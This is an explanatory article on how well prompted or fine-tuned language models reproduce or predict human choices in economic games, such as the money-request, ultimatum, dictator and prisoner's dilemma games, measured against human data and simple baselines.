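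The prompts to always pick a given number fit the first game perfectly but failed in the other two. Only the prompts about levels of reasoning carried over to those games. This is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4o can't reproduce human play in this game, but the researchers already knew that Arad and Rubinstein had explained the students' choices by a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and random play, and they told the model to reason in roughly that way. With these prompts, GPT-4o also wrote out its thoughts before choosing, which it apparently didn't do without them. This may account for part of the improvement.

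The students' results in all three versions had been public since 2012, so Manning and Horton also ran four new games. Three copied the earlier versions with numbers from 1 to 10, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. They registered the prompts and collected the model's answers before 955 people on Prolific played. The prompts reduced the divergence from people's choices by 53% to 73% compared with plain GPT-4o. The prompts predicted the new participants' choices better than the Tel Aviv students' choices did in the basic and cycle games, but worse in the costless game.

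### A uniform guess in 1,490 games

The 1,490 games from the larger experiment are a harder test because many have little in common with the original. Manning and Horton used the same prompts and weights and compared the results with several alternatives, including the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k reasoning. In this model, level-0 players choose at random and everyone else best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The table shows how much more probability the prompted GPT-4o assigned to people's actual choices than each alternative did.

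| Alternative | Advantage of the prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 times |

The prompted model beat plain GPT-4o, the cognitive hierarchy model and the equilibrium, but all three predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess. Dividing their ratios by the one in the last row shows that the uniform guess gave those choices 1.26, 1.21 and 1.13 times as much probability as they did, respectively. The prompted model's advantage over the uniform guess was modest, and it was statistically significant for only seven of the eleven kinds of bonus rule.

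This scoring method penalizes confident mistakes, which helps the uniform guess. Manning and Horton reduced this effect by mixing 20% random play into the predictions of GPT-4o and the equilibrium. The cognitive hierarchy model already included about that much random play. The prompted model looks better when judged by its top predictions. People chose its most likely option 24% of the time and one of its top three 53% of the time, compared with about 9% and 26% for random guesses.

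Manning and Horton did not train a statistical model on earlier games because they had no large, representative set of results. They also argue that such a model would need retraining whenever a game introduced a new kind of rule, while a prompt works with any game a researcher can describe. Their experiment shows that the prompts are flexible, but not whether they would outperform a statistical model trained on a few hundred of these games.

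### Matching a crowd across games and missing each game

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to test prompts learned from people's behaviour. It also drew on public goods games and a bargaining game in which three people trade chips. One language model used records of earlier play to score people from 0 to 10 on features taken from the research literature. A second model then played as those people. Na and colleagues picked the feature that most improved the match with human play in one set of games, and tested it on new people in games with different rules.

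In the table, 0 is the score of a baseline that uses no information about people, such as random play, and 100 is the agreement expected between two groups of people. The general personas are ready-made descriptions from other studies, and the table shows the score for the best of three collections.

| Information in the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | Money-request games |
|---|---|---|---|
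| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general personas | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One selected feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All available features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

Giving the model one well-chosen feature of a person worked at least as well as giving it a full profile. In the public goods games, the best feature was how sharply a person cuts their contributions after others behave badly. Theory alone was a poor guide to which features would help. Telling the model how readily a person made promises moved its play further from people's, even though economists have good reasons to think that promises matter in these games.

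The score for the money-request games can mislead because Na and colleagues pooled choices from all the games with the same kind of bonus. If everybody picks the highest number in one game and the lowest in another, a simulation that swaps the two will match the pooled choices perfectly and be wrong in both games. A researcher who wants to know how a change in the rules will affect people needs a game-by-game comparison. When Na and colleagues made that comparison, the model did better without a profile than with one.

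The profiles also didn't carry over reliably from one kind of game to another. The feature selected for the money-request games scored −68.0 in the public goods games, far below the score with no profile, but profiles from public goods and bargaining improved the match in the money-request games. Na and colleagues suggest that richer records of behaviour may reveal more about people than a single choice of number does, though they did not test this explanation separately.

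### One person in several games

All these methods try to match how populations play. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, tried to match individuals as well. They assigned GPT-4.1 a level from 1 to 5 on each of up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. A person might be a 2 for altruism and a 4 for risk aversion. Using all five traits gives 3,125 (5⁵) possible types.

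The human data again came from MobLab, with 78,657 people in ten roles. When Jackson and colleagues fitted a separate mixture of types to each role, three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to match most of the distributions closely. This shows that the model can produce the full variety of human choices. The match isn't a prediction, because they chose the weights for each role using the same choices they were trying to match.

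To match individuals, the researchers looked for the one type that best fit all of a person's choices, using 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. The median error fell from 28.8% of the range of possible choices without a type to 13.2% with a single trait. About a quarter of the people remained more than 10% away from every type, whichever traits they used.

Some of this improvement comes from having more types to choose from. Each person made only about five choices, and the search covered up to 3,125 types. Jackson and colleagues checked for this with traits that should have no bearing on the games, such as liking the colour orange or how much milk a person takes in coffee. Even one of these reduced the error substantially, because changing its level made the model's choices vary. Adding more irrelevant traits soon stopped helping, while a second and third economic trait continued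 to improve the match. The economic traits therefore carry some information, but a good fit with a trait called "trust" is weak evidence that trust explains a person's choices.

In a fairer test, Jackson and colleagues left out one game, found each person's type from the other games, and used it to predict the person's choice in the missing one. They compared these predictions with those of a gradient-boosted tree, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The tree had an advantage because it was trained on other people's choices in the missing game.

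| Prediction | Average error, relative to the tree |
|---|---|
| Statistical tree | 1.00 |
| Best types | 1.11 |
| Choice of a random person | 1.43 |
| Random number in the range | 1.73 |

The types came close to the tree, although the figure of 1.11 somewhat overstates their accuracy because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game. The comparison omits an even simpler rule, which is to predict the median human choice for everybody. If people's choices were spread evenly over the range, predicting with a random person's choice would give an error a third larger than predicting with the median. The median rule would then have an error of about 1.07, slightly better than the types. Real choices cluster at certain numbers, so this is only a rough guide, but the types may have predicted little about how one person differs from another.

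Unlike the median rule, the types don't need human data from the game, so they would be most useful for games that nobody has played. This test can't show how well they work in such games, because GPT-4.1 had probably learned about all the games during training. Several of the researchers own stakes in MobLab, whose data they used, or in Expected Parrot.

### Separate agents and a record of earlier rounds

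The problem may instead be the set-up rather than the prompt. In Sreedhar and Chilton's ultimatum game, two separate GPT-4 agents followed the researchers' rules for fair and greedy behaviour 88% of the time, compared with 50% when one model played both sides. The table shows that the difference depended on the characters.

| Proposer and responder | One GPT-4 | Two GPT-4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, fair | 100% | 100% |
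| Fair, greedy | 40% | 80% |
| Greedy, fair | 50% | 90% |
| Greedy, greedy | 10% | 80% |

Each cell covers only ten simulations. The set-ups also differed in more than the number of agents. The separate agents had a memory and a planning step, and neither had information about the other's character. Sreedhar and Chilton trace nearly all the failures to the strategies the models wrote beforehand. A single model often left out what a player would do after an offer was accepted or refused, which suggests that asking for two complete strategies at once was part of the problem.

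Sreedhar and Chilton argue that the models weren't simply repeating published games, because a single model would then have done well too. That doesn't follow, since a model may know the game and still write an incomplete strategy. The score also doesn't show that two agents can predict people, because the test didn't include any individual's choices, and a short program containing the researchers' rules would have scored 100% without a language model.

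Memory might also make models play more like people, who react to earlier rounds in repeated games. In October 2026, Gao and Raffo had five small open models play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. The options were "blue" and "yellow", and the prompt asked the model to play as a human who can't compute the best strategy. In one condition, the model had a fixed partner and saw the history of the game. In the other, it was told that its partner would keep changing.

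| Player | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated half as often when their partners changed as when they kept the same partner. Qwen's cooperation rate stayed the same, Gemma's hardly changed, and Phi's and Llama 3.1 8B's rose. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to people's, but it was only half the human rate. Cooperating at random half the time would have come at least as close to the human rate in both conditions as Qwen, Gemma or Phi did.

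Each result comes from a single run, and the study had no fixed-partner game without a history, so it can't isolate the effect of memory. Still, a record of earlier rounds and an instruction to act human were not enough to make these models play like people. Much larger models may do better. GPT-5.2, for example, reacted to its partners much as tit-for-tat does.

### Training a model on people's choices

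Researchers can also train a model on human choices. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the 108 students' choices, but they tested it on the same choices. Binz and colleagues built Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than existing cognitive models did, including on some tasks with new stories or altered rules.

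This is a stronger test than fitting a mixture because it tests predictions of individual choices by new people and compares the model with statistical models. But a model trained on long records of choices can predict the next choice from patterns in the earlier ones, such as a tendency to repeat the last answer, without using the rules of the task. Researchers can check for this by removing or changing the instructions. If the predictions stay the same when the rules no longer support them, the model has learned regularities in the answers and may fail in a new game. One-shot games are also harder to predict because there are no earlier choices to learn from.

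Telling a model more about a person does not easily replace this training. According to Na and colleagues, a 2026 study by Binz and others found across a broad collection of experiments that adding participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers to the prompt did little to improve predictions of their individual responses.

### Asking for a prediction instead

Researchers who only want to know what people will do can ask a model to predict it instead of asking the model to play. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol asked GPT-4 to estimate the distribution of people's choices in a range of dictator games, and compared the estimates with real experiments. They published the work as a public benchmark in 2025.

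In the standard game, 34.7% of people gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything. GPT-4 predicted peaks at these three points but got their sizes wrong. Its predictions were still far more varied than its own play in Mei and colleagues' experiment, where it gave half every time. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast between prediction and play in models from 2026. A model's failure to play like people is therefore poor evidence that it can't predict how they play.

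Published data already give the sizes of the peaks for the standard dictator game, so a researcher wouldn't need a model to predict them. Predictions would be more useful for games that nobody has run, and Manning and Horton's 1,490 games could be used to test how well models make them. A researcher could take a model whose training ended before those results were published and ask it for the full distribution of choices in each game. The researcher could then compare its predictions with a uniform guess and with those of a statistical model trained on some of the other games.
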